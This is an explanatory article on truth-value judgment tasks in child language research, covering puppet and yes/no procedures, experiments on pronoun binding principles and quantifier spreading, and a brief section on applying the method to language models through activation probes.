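# Truth-value judgment tasks: from testing children's grammar to probing language models

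## What is a truth-value judgment task?

A truth-value judgment task tests how someone understands a sentence. The person learns about a situation, hears a sentence, and judges whether the sentence is true or false of that situation. Linguists developed the test in the late 1970s and the 1980s for children too young to discuss grammar, and it is still a standard way to find out which meanings a small child can give a sentence. Since 2024, researchers have also run a version on language models, the programs behind AI chatbots.

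This trial uses a sentence that Crain and McKee (1985), in *Acquisition of Structural Restrictions on Anaphora*, tested with children between two and five. (Anaphora is the use of a word like "he" to refer to someone named elsewhere.) A child sits with two adults and some toys. One adult acts out and describes a short event in which a lion inside a box steals some chickens. The other adult works a puppet, Kermit the Frog, who then says, "When he stole the chickens, the lion was inside the box." The child already knows to feed Kermit a cookie if what he says is true and a rag if it isn't. The child feeds him the cookie, one of the adults records the response, and they go on to the next event.

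Every trial has the same three parts. The *situation* is what the child judges the sentence against, which the experimenter acts out, shows in a picture or describes. The *test sentence* is the sentence the child judges, here Kermit's remark about the lion. The *response* is what the child does, and it has only two possible values. Any claim the experimenter makes about the child's grammar is an inference from a series of these responses.

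### Two versions

The child can respond in two ways, which Gordon's 1996 methods chapter, *The Truth-Value Judgment Task*, treats as two versions of one task.

In the yes/no version, the experimenter asks a question about the situation. Gordon and Chafetz used this version in 1986 to study passive sentences. A child saw a picture and heard a short story, such as one about a boy called John who wakes up and hears music on the radio. The experimenter then asked two questions, "Was the music heard by John?" and "Was John heard by the music?" A child who understands the passive says yes to the first and no to the second. The experimenters told the child beforehand that one answer would be yes and the other no, hoping that a child who expected a second question would listen more closely to both.

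In the reward or punishment version, a puppet makes a statement and the child feeds it something nice if it is right or something nasty, such as a rag, if it is wrong. Ambridge and Rowland (2013), in *Experimental methods in studying child language acquisition*, point out that children may not want to contradict an adult, especially one they have just met. Feeding the puppet a rag lets them disagree without speaking. The rag is also funny, which helps to make "no" as attractive an answer as "yes". Benders, Rattanasone and colleagues (2024), in *Experimental methods to study child language*, add that children correct a puppet more readily than they correct an experimenter, especially if the puppet seems inattentive or a bit silly. In the procedure they describe, the child tells the puppet whether it got the story right and, if it didn't, explains what really happened.

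The choice between yes/no questions and a puppet is mostly a matter of convenience. Turning a complicated sentence into a question may make it harder for the child to process, but the puppet version usually requires a second adult. Experimenters have tended to use yes/no questions with pictures and puppets with acted-out stories, but this pairing isn't required. Sometimes neither version works. Gordon and Filomena Sandalo tried the puppet task with the Kadiweu, an indigenous people in Brazil, whose children had never seen a puppet, reacted with both curiosity and fear, and often ended up crying. Yes/no questions weren't an option because the Kadiweu language has no words for "yes" and "no", so the researchers asked the children who had said what.

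(Some writers keep the name "truth-value judgment" for the puppet version alone. Ambridge and Rowland note that people often use the terms interchangeably, and Gordon's wider use is the more convenient one.)

### Where the task came from

Accounts of the task's origin differ, mainly because they date different versions of it. Gordon traces the older version, a plain yes/no question about a situation, to a 1978 study by Abrams and colleagues. They asked children questions with passives and cleft sentences (such as "It was the dog that chased the cat") and examined whether the answers were a valid measure of comprehension. Gordon says the method then went unused for years. Thornton's 2017 chapter, *The Truth Value Judgment Task*, dates the "dynamic" version, in which an event is acted out in front of a child and a puppet, to Crain and McKee's 1985 paper.

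Their paper reported that young children let a pronoun come before the name it stands for, where adult grammar allows it. Gordon and Chafetz revived the yes/no version a year later and found that a child's success with the passive of a given verb stayed much the same from one week to the next. In 1998 Stephen Crain and Rosalind Thornton described the puppet procedure at length in a handbook, *Investigations in Universal Grammar* (universal grammar is the theory that humans have an inborn faculty for language). Thornton reports that researchers still widely use the handbook's version of the task, alongside later adaptations, including one for special properties of Mandarin Chinese.

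Benders and colleagues call the task the "gold standard" for investigating how children interpret sentences. One of those colleagues is Thornton, who is closely associated with the task, so the praise isn't independent. But Ambridge and Rowland also make it their first choice for testing which interpretations of a sentence a child will allow.

Researchers differ on the minimum age for the task. Crain and McKee worked with two-year-olds, and Gordon thinks children that young can do it if they get some training first, but Benders and colleagues put the starting age at three. The task has no obvious upper age limit. Gordon suggested in 1996 that it might suit adults with aphasia and people learning a second language, since both groups may understand more than their speech shows. Second-language researchers did take it up. Ionin and Zyzik (2014), in *Judgment and Interpretation Tasks in Second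 Language Research*, covered it as one of several methods used with learners, and by 2025 there was enough work for Shaohua Fang and Elaine Francis to publish a review of truth-value judgment tasks in second-language research.

### How it differs from other tests

The truth-value judgment task is most easily confused with the grammaticality judgment task, in which the child hears a sentence and says whether it was "good" or "silly", or rewards a puppet who "said it right". A grammaticality judgment is only meaningful if the child takes "silly" to refer to the sentence's form, and young children often don't. According to Ambridge and Rowland, children below the age of three or four tend to judge whether the sentence is true, or whether the action in it is naughty. Thornton's *Judgments of Acceptability, Truth, and Felicity in Child Language* (2021) reports that grammaticality judgments are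 extremely hard for most children under six, but that truth-value judgments work from age three.

To judge whether a sentence is true, children have to understand it, using whatever grammar they have at the time, and compare its meaning with what happened. They can do this without reflecting on the sentence's form. Gordon assumes only that children have some notion of truth as a match between what someone says and the situation, which is a weaker assumption than that they have intuitions about grammar.

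In an act-out task, the experimenter gives the child toys and an instruction, such as "Make Ernie kick Big Bird". The child acts out only one reading, so the experimenter doesn't learn which others the child would accept. Gordon's example is a 1977 study in which Tavakolian asked children aged three to five to act out "For him to kiss the lion would make the duck happy". Most of them had a third animal, which the sentence does not mention, do the kissing. Adults may also take "him" to be a third animal, so the children's choice shows only that they preferred that reading. It doesn't show that they don't allow "him" to refer to a duck mentioned later in the sentence. In a truth-value judgment task, the experimenter makes the disputed reading true in the story and checks whether the child accepts the sentence.

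Acting out is also harder than it looks. Ambridge and Rowland mention a study of children just under three in which only four out of ten did better than chance on simple sentences with a made-up verb. The child has to hold the sentence in mind while planning what to do with the toys, and may grab a favorite toy and make it perform the action.

Picture choice is less demanding for the child, who hears "The cat was pushed by the dog" and points to one of two pictures. It works from about two years of age and nearly always yields a clear answer. However, states of mind such as knowing or liking something are much harder to draw than a dog pushing a cat, so a child who fails on passives with such verbs may have misunderstood the picture rather than the sentence. Pointing, like acting out, also shows only which reading the child prefers. A child who hears "Mama Bear is washing her" and points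 to Mama Bear washing Goldilocks might also have accepted the sentence for a picture of Mama Bear washing herself, a reading that adult grammar rules out.

Eye-tracking, the most technical of the alternatives, answers a different question. Researchers record where a child looks while a sentence unfolds, and from that they can infer something about how the child arrives at a meaning. A truth-value judgment comes too late for that, since it registers only the meaning the child ended up with. On the other hand, Benders and colleagues point out that a child's gaze typically does not reveal which meanings the child rejects, and a truth-value judgment does. (It is also cheap. A few toys will do, where a good eye-tracker costs upwards of €20,000.)

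The task cannot directly test production or grammaticality. The child never has to say anything longer than "yes", although an experimenter can elicit some speech by having Kermit ask, after getting the rag, what he should have said. A child may also find a meaning for an odd sentence, see that the meaning fits the story, and hand over the cookie, so the cookie is not evidence that the child considers the sentence well formed.

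Questions with "who" or "what" are also awkward to test because they are neither true nor false. "Was John heard by the music?" contains a statement for the child to judge, but "Who did the lion kiss?" does not. Gordon suggests embedding the question in a statement ("Grover knows who the lion kissed before eating"), but admits that this is cumbersome. McDaniel and McKee found a neater solution in 1992. They had someone ask Kermit the question and let the child judge his answer.

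### Competence and performance

Much of the argument over methods depends on the distinction between competence and performance. Competence is what a person knows of a language, while performance is what they show on a particular occasion, which also depends on memory, attention and the demands of the task. Researchers can usually assume that adults have the knowledge being studied, so they measure reaction times to learn how adults store and retrieve it. With three-year-olds, researchers are often trying to find out whether the child has the knowledge at all.

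Researchers cannot observe competence directly, so they infer it from performance, and the inference can be wrong. In one older test of the passive, the child hears "Mickey was kicked by Goofy" and has to answer "Who did it?" The question works for kicking, but with hearing or liking, nobody is really *doing* anything. There is also evidence that children are worse at remembering who was involved when the verb does not describe an action, even in active sentences. A low score on "The music was heard by John" might therefore be due to poor memory for the story rather than difficulty with the passive. The truth-value judgment task reduces this risk because the picture or toys can stay in view while the child checks the sentence against them. Gordon claims only that the task generally minimizes such effects "if constructed properly".

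Ambridge and Rowland see a consensus forming against the view, once held by some linguists, that performance is so indirect a guide to competence as to be almost useless. To compensate for this indirectness, they recommend using several methods and building in controls. For example, if a child cannot produce a passive sentence, the experimenter should also try to elicit an active sentence of the same length, in case length was the problem.

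Controls still leave room for judgment. *Learnability and linguistic performance* (Drozd, 2004), a review article on Crain and Thornton's handbook, describes Crain and Thornton as committed to learnability as a constraint on theories, experiments and the interpretation of results. Learnability is the requirement that a theory explain how a child could arrive at the adult language. A researcher who expects children to have the competence will attribute their mistakes to performance more readily than one who doesn't, and the distinction between competence and performance can't by itself be used to determine which researcher is right.

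### From children to language models

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. It works on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the model computes a long list of numbers, then revises it in a series of steps called *layers*. At each layer, the list can incorporate information from earlier tokens, so the list for "her" may come to depend on whether Goldilocks or Snow White appeared earlier in the text. The list for one token at one layer is an *activation*. Anyone who runs a model on their own machine can read out its activations, whereas a psychologist has no such access to a child's internal processing. But an activation consists of thousands of unlabeled numbers, which a person cannot interpret just by looking at them.

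A *probe* is a simple classifier, separate from the language model, that learns to identify one property from the model's activations. In the simplest case, the researcher collects many sentences known to be true or false, runs the model on them, stores the activations, and adjusts the classifier until it can tell the true sentences from the false ones. Given the activation for a new sentence, the probe then returns a probability that the sentence is true. The model does not have to answer any question, and the probe does not change the model's computations.

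In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) used such probes to apply the same form of test to four language models. They took the test's name from the work on children, citing Gordon's chapter. The model reads a sentence that describes a situation, then a second sentence whose truth depends on the first. Schouten and colleagues read a probability from the activations at each layer, in place of the child's choice of a cookie or a rag.

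## How can a yes or a no reveal a child's grammar?

When a child feeds Kermit a cookie, the experimenter learns that the child found a true meaning for Kermit's sentence. But this reveals very little about the child's grammar unless the experimenter chose a story that would lead children with different grammars to give different answers.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether children have a rule that removes one of a sentence's two readings. She makes up a story in which the reading that the rule removes is true and the other is false. A child who has the rule can find only the false reading and says no, while a child who lacks it can also find the true reading and says yes. Gordon considers it crucial that the story contain something that fits the incorrect grammar, and that a child with that grammar give the opposite answer from a child with the correct one. He also wants the two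 readings to be equally prominent, since a child may miss a reading just because the story drew attention to other characters.

Experimenters assume that children say yes when they can find both a true and a false reading of a sentence. Lukyanenko, Conroy and Lidz (2014) argue in *Is She Patting Katie?* that children do this because they expect people to speak truthfully. On this assumption, a child's repeated no is strong evidence that his grammar doesn't allow the true reading. A yes is weaker evidence that it does, because children also lean towards yes for reasons unrelated to grammar.

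### The lion and the Smurf

Crain and McKee used this design to settle an argument about pronouns. In Tavakolian's act-out study, most children took "him" to be a third animal, not the duck named later in the sentence. Guasti and Chierchia (1999), in *Backward Versus Forward Anaphora*, explain that researchers took such results to mean that young children have a rule that a pronoun can't refer to someone named later in the sentence. If so, children would start with word-order rules like this one and only later acquire rules about how words group into phrases. But an act-out task shows only which reading a child prefers, so Crain and McKee asked for judgments instead.

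Adult English has a different rule, called Principle C. It is part of binding theory, Noam Chomsky's 1981 account of when two expressions in a sentence can refer to the same individual. Under Principle C, a pronoun can't refer to the same individual as a name, or a description such as "the lion", that the pronoun *c-commands*. A pronoun c-commands everything else in the smallest phrase that contains the pronoun and at least one other word.

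In "He ate the hamburger when the Smurf was inside the fence", everything after "he" forms one predicate, so the smallest phrase that contains "he" and another word is the whole sentence. "He" therefore c-commands "the Smurf" and cannot refer to the Smurf. In "When he stole the chickens, the lion was inside the box", the smallest such phrase is "he stole the chickens". "The lion" is outside that phrase, so "he" can refer to the lion.

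In both sentences the pronoun comes before the description, so a child with a word-order rule would treat them alike. Suppose the lion stole the chickens from inside his box, the Smurf ate the hamburger inside the fence, and nobody else in either story did these things. Each sentence is then true if "he" refers to the lion or the Smurf mentioned in it, and false otherwise. Three kinds of children would answer as follows.

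| The child's rule | "When he stole the chickens, the lion was inside the box" | "He ate the hamburger when the Smurf was inside the fence" |
|---|---|---|
| Structural rule (Principle C) | Yes | No |
| Word-order rule (no pronoun before its name) | No | No |
| No rule | Yes | Yes |

The test needs both sentences because a child who accepts the lion sentence might have Principle C or no rule at all, and a child who rejects the Smurf sentence might have Principle C or a word-order rule. Only a child with Principle C should accept the lion sentence and reject the Smurf sentence.

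The children mostly did this. Guasti and Chierchia report that children from about the age of three accepted sentences like the lion one 73% of the time and rejected sentences like the Smurf one 88% of the time. Lukyanenko and colleagues give the same rates but describe the children as three- and four-year-olds, a narrower range than Gordon gives.

Children with a word-order rule should almost never have accepted the lion sentence. Children with no rule should have accepted the two sentences equally often, even if they didn't always look for a true reading. If they had picked a referent for "he" at random, for example, they would have accepted each sentence about half the time. In fact, the children accepted the lion sentence 73% of the time and the Smurf sentence 12% of the time.

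These are group averages, though. If a quarter of the children had a word-order rule and the rest had Principle C, the group would also accept the lion sentence about 75% of the time. So the averages show that children in general don't use a word-order rule, but not that every child had Principle C. To find that out, an experimenter must look at each child's answers to both kinds of sentence.

More than one structural rule would also produce the right pattern. Lukyanenko and colleagues point out that a small set of sentences is always compatible with many descriptions of what the child knows, and that this pair eliminates one in particular, the word-order rule. A child might, for example, have a much narrower rule, that a pronoun in the main clause can't refer to anyone in a "when" clause after it. She would answer exactly like a child with Principle C. Researchers can tell the two rules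 apart only by testing other constructions.

Guasti and Chierchia got a compatible result in Italian without asking for judgments. Twelve children aged four and five watched a story in which, for example, one smurf watched television and planted flowers. A frog puppet described the story, and the child then had to tell a bear what the frog had said. The children changed the structure of the sentence 84% of the time when Principle C ruled out the meaning that fitted the story, and 54% of the time when it didn't. The high rate of changes even in the second case shows that the children clearly found the sentences hard to repeat, but difficulty alone would not explain why they made changes so much more often in the first.

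### Who scratched whom?

The experimenter needs two sentences that call for opposite answers for the lion and the Smurf. Sometimes she can fit both readings into one story and make them about equally prominent. Gordon's example is an experiment that Stephen Crain described in 1991.

Big Bird, Bert and Grover go for a walk with RoboCop and a Ghostbuster. Mosquitoes bite everyone except RoboCop and the Ghostbuster, who are wearing metal suits. Big Bird has the most bites and can't scratch them properly, so RoboCop and the Ghostbuster offer to help him. Bert and Grover turn down their help because they can reach their own bites. Kermit then says, "I know who they scratched. Bert and Grover."

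If "they" refers to RoboCop and the Ghostbuster, Kermit is wrong, since they helped Big Bird. If "they" could refer to Bert and Grover, Kermit would be correctly claiming that Bert and Grover scratched themselves. Adults don't get that reading. "Who" asks about those who were scratched, so its basic position is after "scratched", and English moves it to the front, past "they". When a question word crosses a pronoun like this, the pronoun can't refer to the people the question is about. Linguists call this restriction *strong crossover*, and many, including Guasti and Chierchia, treat it as another effect of Principle C.

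So a child who has the restriction should feed Kermit the rag. The experimenter can then ask the child to correct Kermit, since a child who lost track of the story might also feed him the rag. The answer "They scratched Big Bird" would confirm that the child took "they" to be RoboCop and the Ghostbuster. Gordon recommends such follow-up questions in any study, but warns that a child may hear one as a hint that she answered wrongly and change her later answers. The experimenter should therefore ask in a friendly tone, as if carrying on the conversation.

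Giving Kermit a rag could have a simpler explanation here, though. Just before Kermit speaks, Grover says he doesn't need RoboCop and the Ghostbuster, so a child might take "they" to mean those two because she has just heard their names. That would be a preference, like the choice of a third animal in Tavakolian's study, and the argument for a prohibition depends on the assumption that children search for a true reading before they reject a sentence. The case is stronger if rejection stays high with other stories and sentences. Guasti and Chierchia cite a 1990 study by Rosalind Thornton that used "I know who he said has the best smile". In that study, 92% of the time, children rejected the reading in which someone had praised his own smile.

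### Asking the question both ways

Gordon and Chafetz solved the same problem for the passive with their paired questions, "Was the music heard by John?" and "Was John heard by the music?"

A child who understands the passive answers yes and then no. A child who takes the first noun to be the one doing the hearing answers no and then yes, because she understands the questions as "Did the music hear John?" and "Did John hear the music?" A child who ignores the grammar and combines John, music and hearing in the only sensible way says yes both times. In a task where the child only picks a matching picture or moves toys, that sensible guess would be correct, so a sentence like this couldn't reveal whether the child knows the passive. The yes/no questions can, because the child has to say no to one that uses the same words as the other.

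For this reason Gordon and Chafetz scored the pair of answers as a unit. They also trained the children beforehand with, for example, a picture of a box on a table and the questions "Is the box on the table?" and "Is the table on the box?" A child who said yes to both could learn the task before the test began, so the experimenters wouldn't have to discard her answers about the passive.

Gordon and Chafetz studied why children have more trouble with the passive of "hear" or "like" than with the passive of "kick". They suspected that children learn the passive verb by verb and don't hear many passives of verbs like "hear". If so, a child should succeed with the same verbs when tested again a week later. The children's answers were highly consistent, which supported this explanation. With single questions, that consistency would have been hard to interpret, because a child who always said yes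 would also have been perfectly consistent.

### How many right answers come from guessing?

Before treating correct answers as evidence of a rule, an experimenter has to know how many a child without the rule would get right by chance. Gordon shows that this number depends on where in the process the child guesses, so it need not be half, even with only two possible responses.

His example is "The dog said that the monkey is washing himself", with a cat and a squirrel looking on. In adult English, "himself" can only be the monkey. If the monkey is washing himself, the correct answer is yes. A child who isn't listening and picks yes or no at random will be right half the time. A child who is listening carefully but has no idea whom "himself" refers to picks one of the four animals at random, checks whether the monkey is washing that animal, and answers accordingly, so she will be right only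 a quarter of the time.

The difference grows over several trials. The child who guesses between yes and no has a 1 in 2 chance of being right on each trial, so the probability of four correct answers in a row is (1/2)⁴, or 1/16. That is about 6%, just above the 5% threshold that psychologists commonly use. For the child who guesses among the animals, the probability is (1/4)⁴, or 1/256, about 0.4%, so four correct answers are much stronger evidence against guessing in that task.

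The one-quarter figure also depends on the story. Suppose the monkey is washing the dog instead, so the correct answer is no. The child who picks an animal at random is now wrong only when she picks the dog, so she would be right three quarters of the time on a test of only false sentences, without knowing the rule. Using equal numbers of true and false sentences, as Gordon recommends, brings her average down to a half.

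Children can also get paired questions right by guessing. A child who answers each question about John and the radio at random gets both right a quarter of the time. But Gordon and Chafetz had told the children that one answer would be yes and the other no. A child who remembers this and guesses which is which gets both right half the time.

Misjudging how well children would score by guessing can reverse the conclusion. Grimshaw and Rosen, in *Knowledge and Obedience*, discuss a 1986 study by Deutsch, Koster and Koster in which six-year-olds heard a sentence with a pronoun and chose among four pictures. They were right 53% of the time, which would look like guessing in a yes/no task but is more than twice the chance rate with four pictures.

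Running more trials reduces the effect of chance, but young children can only do so many. Gordon thinks most children between three and five can manage about 20 test sentences if the stories are short, but he suggests 8 to 10 for two-year-olds. An experimenter who divides these among several types of sentence may get only two or three answers of each type from each child, and so have to rely on group averages.

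### Knowing a rule and obeying it

The children in Crain and McKee's study rejected 88% of the sentences that Principle C rules out. Results are harder to interpret when children reject only about half, as they regularly do with Principle B, another part of Chomsky's binding theory. Roughly, Principle B prevents an ordinary pronoun from referring to the subject of its own clause, so "him" in "Bert patted him" can't refer to Bert.

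Many researchers concluded from these results that young children don't know Principle B, but Grimshaw and Rosen argued in 1990 that the results only show that children don't reliably *obey* it. They proposed testing for knowledge of the principle by comparing how often children accept a sentence when the story fits a reading the principle allows and when it fits one the principle forbids. A child who doesn't know the principle has no reason to treat the two cases differently. If she accepts the forbidden reading less often, she must have noticed something wrong with it, even if she still accepts it often.

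They tried this with twelve children aged four and five, who watched scenes on a television and judged sentences about them. An introductory sentence named both characters, so the pronoun could always refer to someone else.

| Principle | Accepted when the reading was allowed | Accepted when the reading was forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Principle B ("Bert patted him") | 83.3% | 42.0% |
| Principle C ("He hit Bert") | 83.3% | 37.5% |

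Both differences were statistically significant. Two common worries about yes/no answers are that children may like saying yes and that they may not look at the screen. Either habit would lead them to accept more sentences of both kinds, so neither can explain why they accepted one kind twice as often as the other.

An average acceptance rate of 42% could hide two groups, one that always obeyed Principle B and one that never did, so Grimshaw and Rosen checked each child's answers. Each child judged two sentences that violated Principle B. Three children accepted neither, eight accepted one, and one accepted both, so they hadn't split into two groups. But these scores are also close to what random guessing would produce, which is about three children accepting neither sentence, six accepting one, and three accepting both. The claim that the children knew the principle therefore depends entirely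 on the contrast with how they judged the allowed readings.

A child may know a principle and still disobey it. Grimshaw and Rosen's most convincing explanation concerns sentences like "The Smurf is talking to him" when nobody has mentioned anyone but the Smurf. Pronouns normally refer to someone already mentioned, so the child has to break either that convention or Principle B, and may well do each about half the time. A study by McDaniel, Cairns and Hsu, in which 11 of 20 children accepted violations of Principle B, offers some support. Four of the 11 did so only when the pronoun had no one else to refer to. Another four also accepted violations of Principle A, the rule for words like "himself", and may have been saying yes to everything. That leaves three children who had trouble with Principle B in particular.

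This explanation doesn't apply to Grimshaw and Rosen's own experiment, where the pronoun always had another possible referent and the children still accepted 42% of the violations. Grimshaw and Rosen attribute those errors partly to the children's habit of saying yes and partly to inattention.

Their argument also moves too quickly from a difference in acceptance to knowledge of the principle. They call this knowledge the only possible explanation, but a child might simply expect a sentence that mentions two participants to be about two different individuals. She would then readily accept "Bert patted him" when Bert pats Oscar and hesitate when Bert pats himself, without knowing any rule about pronouns. Very young children seem to have an expectation like this. Lukyanenko and colleagues describe a 2012 experiment in which 19-month-olds looked longer at a video of one man pushing another when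 they heard "He's gorping him" than when they heard "He's gorping". Researchers usually attribute this to a simple habit of matching nouns to participants.

Slightly older children must have more than such a habit. Lukyanenko and colleagues showed a pair of videos to 32 children aged about two and a half. In one video, a woman patted another woman, and in the other, a woman patted her own head. The children preferred the video of two women when they heard "She's patting Katie" and the video of one woman when they heard "She's patting herself". Both sentences mention two participants, so a child who only counted nouns would have treated them alike. However, the effect came mainly from children with large vocabularies, and the experiment didn't include a sentence like "She's patting her", the kind that Principle B governs.

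Grodzinsky and Reinhart (1993), in *The Innateness of Binding and Coreference*, made a different objection. They agreed that children who don't know a principle should treat allowed and forbidden readings alike, but argued that when children treat them differently, the linguist may have misdescribed the principle. In their view, "Bert patted him" isn't a proper test of Principle B.

Grodzinsky and Reinhart distinguish two ways for a pronoun to be connected with another expression. In "Every actress adores her friends", "her" stands for each actress in turn, like a variable in mathematics, rather than referring to a particular woman. Linguists call this *binding*. In "Most of her friends adore Lucie", "her" and "Lucie" happen to refer to the same woman, which is *coreference*. They claim that Principle B restricts only binding and that a separate rule covers coreference. To apply that rule,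 a listener has to construct the version of the sentence with binding and check whether it would mean anything different. They think children know this rule too but can't reliably make the comparison, so the children guess.

The two accounts make different predictions about sentences with "every". "Every bear" doesn't refer to an individual, so the pronoun in "Is every bear washing her?" can't corefer with it and can only be linked to it by binding. If Grodzinsky and Reinhart are right, children should reject the forbidden reading much more often for this question than for "Is Mama Bear washing her?" Chien and Wexler found this difference in an experiment. According to Grimshaw and Rosen, one group of children rejected the forbidden reading 86% of the time with "every bear" and 46% with "Mama Bear".

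Grimshaw and Rosen replied that children may be reluctant to treat any pronoun as a variable, and may reject the "every bear" sentences for that reason rather than because of Principle B. An experimenter could check this by including sentences in which the bound reading is both allowed and true, such as "Every bear said that Goldilocks was washing her". Children also make other mistakes with "every", so these sentences would need their own controls. The effect also depends on age. Grimshaw and Rosen estimated from Chien and Wexler's graphs that five-year-olds accepted the forbidden reading about 15% of the time with "every" and 54% without it, while children under four accepted it 55% and 70% of the time. The youngest children therefore don't show knowledge of Principle B very clearly, even in the "every" sentences, where Grodzinsky and Reinhart expect them to.

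Principle C raises a further difficulty for Grodzinsky and Reinhart. They don't treat it as part of binding theory, and they explain "She washed Goldilocks" by the same rule of coreference as "Goldilocks washed her". Children should therefore find the two equally hard, and Grodzinsky and Reinhart cite many studies in which children performed around chance on both. The children in Grimshaw and Rosen's study were also about equally bad at both. But Brunetto's *Children's interpretation of epithets* describes it as well established, across several languages, that children up to six or seven let "Goldilocks washed her" mean that Goldilocks washed herself, yet correctly reject that meaning for "She washed Goldilocks". If that is right, children's trouble comparing two versions of a sentence can't fully explain their mistakes with "him" and "her".

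## When does a child reject a true sentence or accept a false one?

Experimenters need a *linking assumption* to interpret a child's response as a judgment of truth. They assume that a child who says yes (or feeds the puppet the cookie) has judged the test sentence true of the situation, and that a child who says no (or feeds it the rag) has judged it false. Experimenters usually leave this assumption unstated, according to *When pragmatics matters more for truth-value judgments*, which models the task mathematically.

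A child can give the wrong answer without violating the assumption. If she gives "every" a meaning that adults don't, she may say no because the sentence is false on her meaning, and her answer is then good evidence about her grammar. But a child who understands the sentence as adults do may also say no because it seemed an odd thing to say, or yes because she likes to agree with adults, and the experimenter can't tell the reason from the response alone.

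### The leftover donkey

Suppose a picture shows three farmers, each feeding a donkey, and a fourth donkey that nobody is feeding. When asked "Is every farmer feeding a donkey?", adults say yes, but young children often say no and point to the fourth donkey. Lidz and Musolino (2002) describe the same error in a 1991 study by Philip and Aurelio, in which children aged three to five saw three mice in cups and one empty cup. Many answered no to "Is every mouse in a cup?" and pointed to the empty cup. Researchers call this error *quantifier spreading* and have also studied it in French, Chinese, Japanese, Dutch and Catalan. A quantifier is a word like "every" or "some" that indicates how many things a statement applies to.

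Philip proposed that these children take "every" to require one-to-one pairing, with no farmer or donkey left over. He called this the *symmetrical interpretation*. It would also explain why children say no to "Is a farmer feeding every donkey?" when a picture shows three donkeys and four farmers. Rakhlin's *A New Pragmatic Account of Quantifier-Spreading* describes the idea as replacing "Are all the Xs some of the Ys?" with "Are all the Xs all the Ys?" If Philip is right, the linking assumption holds, because the child says no to a sentence that is false as she understands it.

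Crain and colleagues replied that the picture gives nobody a reason to ask whether every farmer is feeding a donkey. The farmers all plainly are, and nothing suggests that one of them might not have been. The spare donkey stands out instead, and a child who suspects that it must be there for a reason can only bring it up by saying no.

So they told a story instead. A mother and her two children come in from skiing and find cups of hot apple cider and bottles of soda on a table. The mother takes some cider. The children are tempted by the soda, but she persuades them that cider will warm them up, and each child has a cup. Some cups of cider are left on the table. Kermit then says, "Every skier drank a cup of hot apple cider."

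The leftover cups correspond to the leftover donkey, so a child with the symmetrical interpretation should feed Kermit the rag. Crain and colleagues tested children who had made the error with the donkeys, and these children now gave the adult answer. The researchers attributed the change to *plausible dissent*, which means that the test sentence could have turned out false in the story, so denying it would have made sense. Here, the children nearly drank soda. (Gordon uses an earlier name for the condition, "plausible denial".)

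Gordon accepted that the children understood "every" but doubted the explanation. Among other differences between the two tests, the spare cups play no part in the story, while the spare donkey stands in full view in a still picture. The children may have ignored the cups simply because they were in the background. He suggested pointing out the undrunk cider to see whether the error returned, or making the spare donkey less conspicuous to see whether the error went away.

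A Japanese study, *Quantification without Qualification without Plausible Dissent* (Sugisaki and Isobe, 2001), came close to the second check. According to *Examining children's sensitivity to morphologically-marked focus in the comprehension of question sentences* (Özturhan and Minai, 2026), Sugisaki and Isobe changed the picture so that the spare objects outnumbered the pairs. A single unpaired object stands out, but when most of the objects are unpaired, the pairs stand out instead. The children gave adult-like answers 87.5% of the time, about the same as the 88% that Özturhan and Minai report for Crain and colleagues.

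Their result shows that children can do well without plausible dissent, as Gordon suspected. It is also a problem for Philip's account, because every spare object breaks the one-to-one pairing, so adding more of them should have made the sentence at least as easy to reject. But it doesn't show that plausible dissent is useless, since both changes might help. In another study, which made the spare object less prominent in a different way, 71.8% of answers were adult-like. Skordos, Myers and Barner, who studied the error in terms of what question the child thinks the speaker is asking, got 78% in 2022. These studies used different children and procedures, so we can't use the percentages to rank the explanations.

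In 2012, Minai, Jincho, Yamane and Mazuka recorded children's eye movements during the task. Some children rarely made the error, and the others made it nearly every time. Those who made it looked more at the spare object and did worse on a card-sorting game in which they had to switch from one sorting rule to another. The researchers concluded that these children had trouble turning away from the object once they had noticed it. But a child who thought the sentence was about the spare object would also look at it, so we can't tell from the eye movements alone whether the looking or the interpretation came first.

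Özturhan and Minai tried to direct children's attention through grammar. The Turkish particle *mI* turns a sentence into a yes/no question. At the end of the sentence, it gives a neutral question, "Is every child holding a balloon?" After "every child", it gives something like "Is it every child that is holding a balloon?" Eighteen children aged four and five heard both versions with pictures that included a spare balloon. They gave adult-like answers to 58% of the neutral questions and 68% of those that emphasized "every child".

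The evidence for that improvement is weak. Nine children were right every time in both conditions and three were wrong every time, so only the other six could contribute to the difference. Four of them did better with the emphasis and none did worse. All the children also heard the neutral version first, at least a week before the other, so practice might explain the change. Özturhan and Minai consider this unlikely because most earlier studies found no benefit from practice, and in one long-term study children tested repeatedly between the ages of four and seven made the error more often. They acknowledge one exception. In Minai, Ito and Royer's *Comprehension and processing of the universal quantifier in children, adolescents and adults*, some children switched to adult-like answers partway through a single session.

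The Turkish children did well on control pictures without a spare object. For example, when one cat was awake, they said no to "Is every cat sleeping?" They answered 94% and 99% of such controls correctly in the two conditions, so they knew that one awake cat was enough to make the sentence false. This fits the view that most children know what "every" means and that a conspicuous spare object interferes with their use of it.

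Another explanation is that children understand "every" correctly but infer something extra. Nicolae takes up a 2020 proposal by Denić and Chemla, who compare the error to an inference adults make from sentences with "or". If someone says "Every guest had soup or salad", we normally assume some guests had soup and some had salad. A child might similarly infer that every available donkey has a farmer. She would then say no because the inference is false, even though the sentence is literally true.

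### Every horse didn't jump

Some sentences are true on one reading and false on another. "Every horse didn't jump over the fence" can mean that none of the horses jumped or that not all of them did. The two readings differ in *scope*, the part of the sentence to which a word like "every" or "not" applies. The "none" reading is called the *surface* reading because "every" takes scope over "not", matching their order in the sentence. The "not all" reading is called the *inverse* reading because "not" takes scope over "every".

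*Universal Grammar and the Acquisition of Semantic Knowledge* (Musolino, 1998) began a long series of experiments with such sentences. In a typical story, one of two horses jumps over the fence and the other doesn't. Adults accept the sentence 90 to 100% of the time and five-year-olds only 10 to 20%. If a child says no only when she can't find a true reading, the five-year-olds must be unable to get the "not all" reading. One suggestion was that this inverse reading takes more effort because its scope doesn't follow the word order. Adults under time pressure also favor the surface reading, which does follow the word order.

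But small changes to the story have a large effect. When Musolino and Lidz had the horses succeed at something first, and the puppet said, "Every horse jumped over the log, but every horse didn't jump over the fence," acceptance rose from 15% to 60%. Viau and colleagues later found that the early success raised acceptance even when the puppet didn't mention the log. Children accepted 50% of the sentences over three trials with an early success, then 80% over three trials without one.

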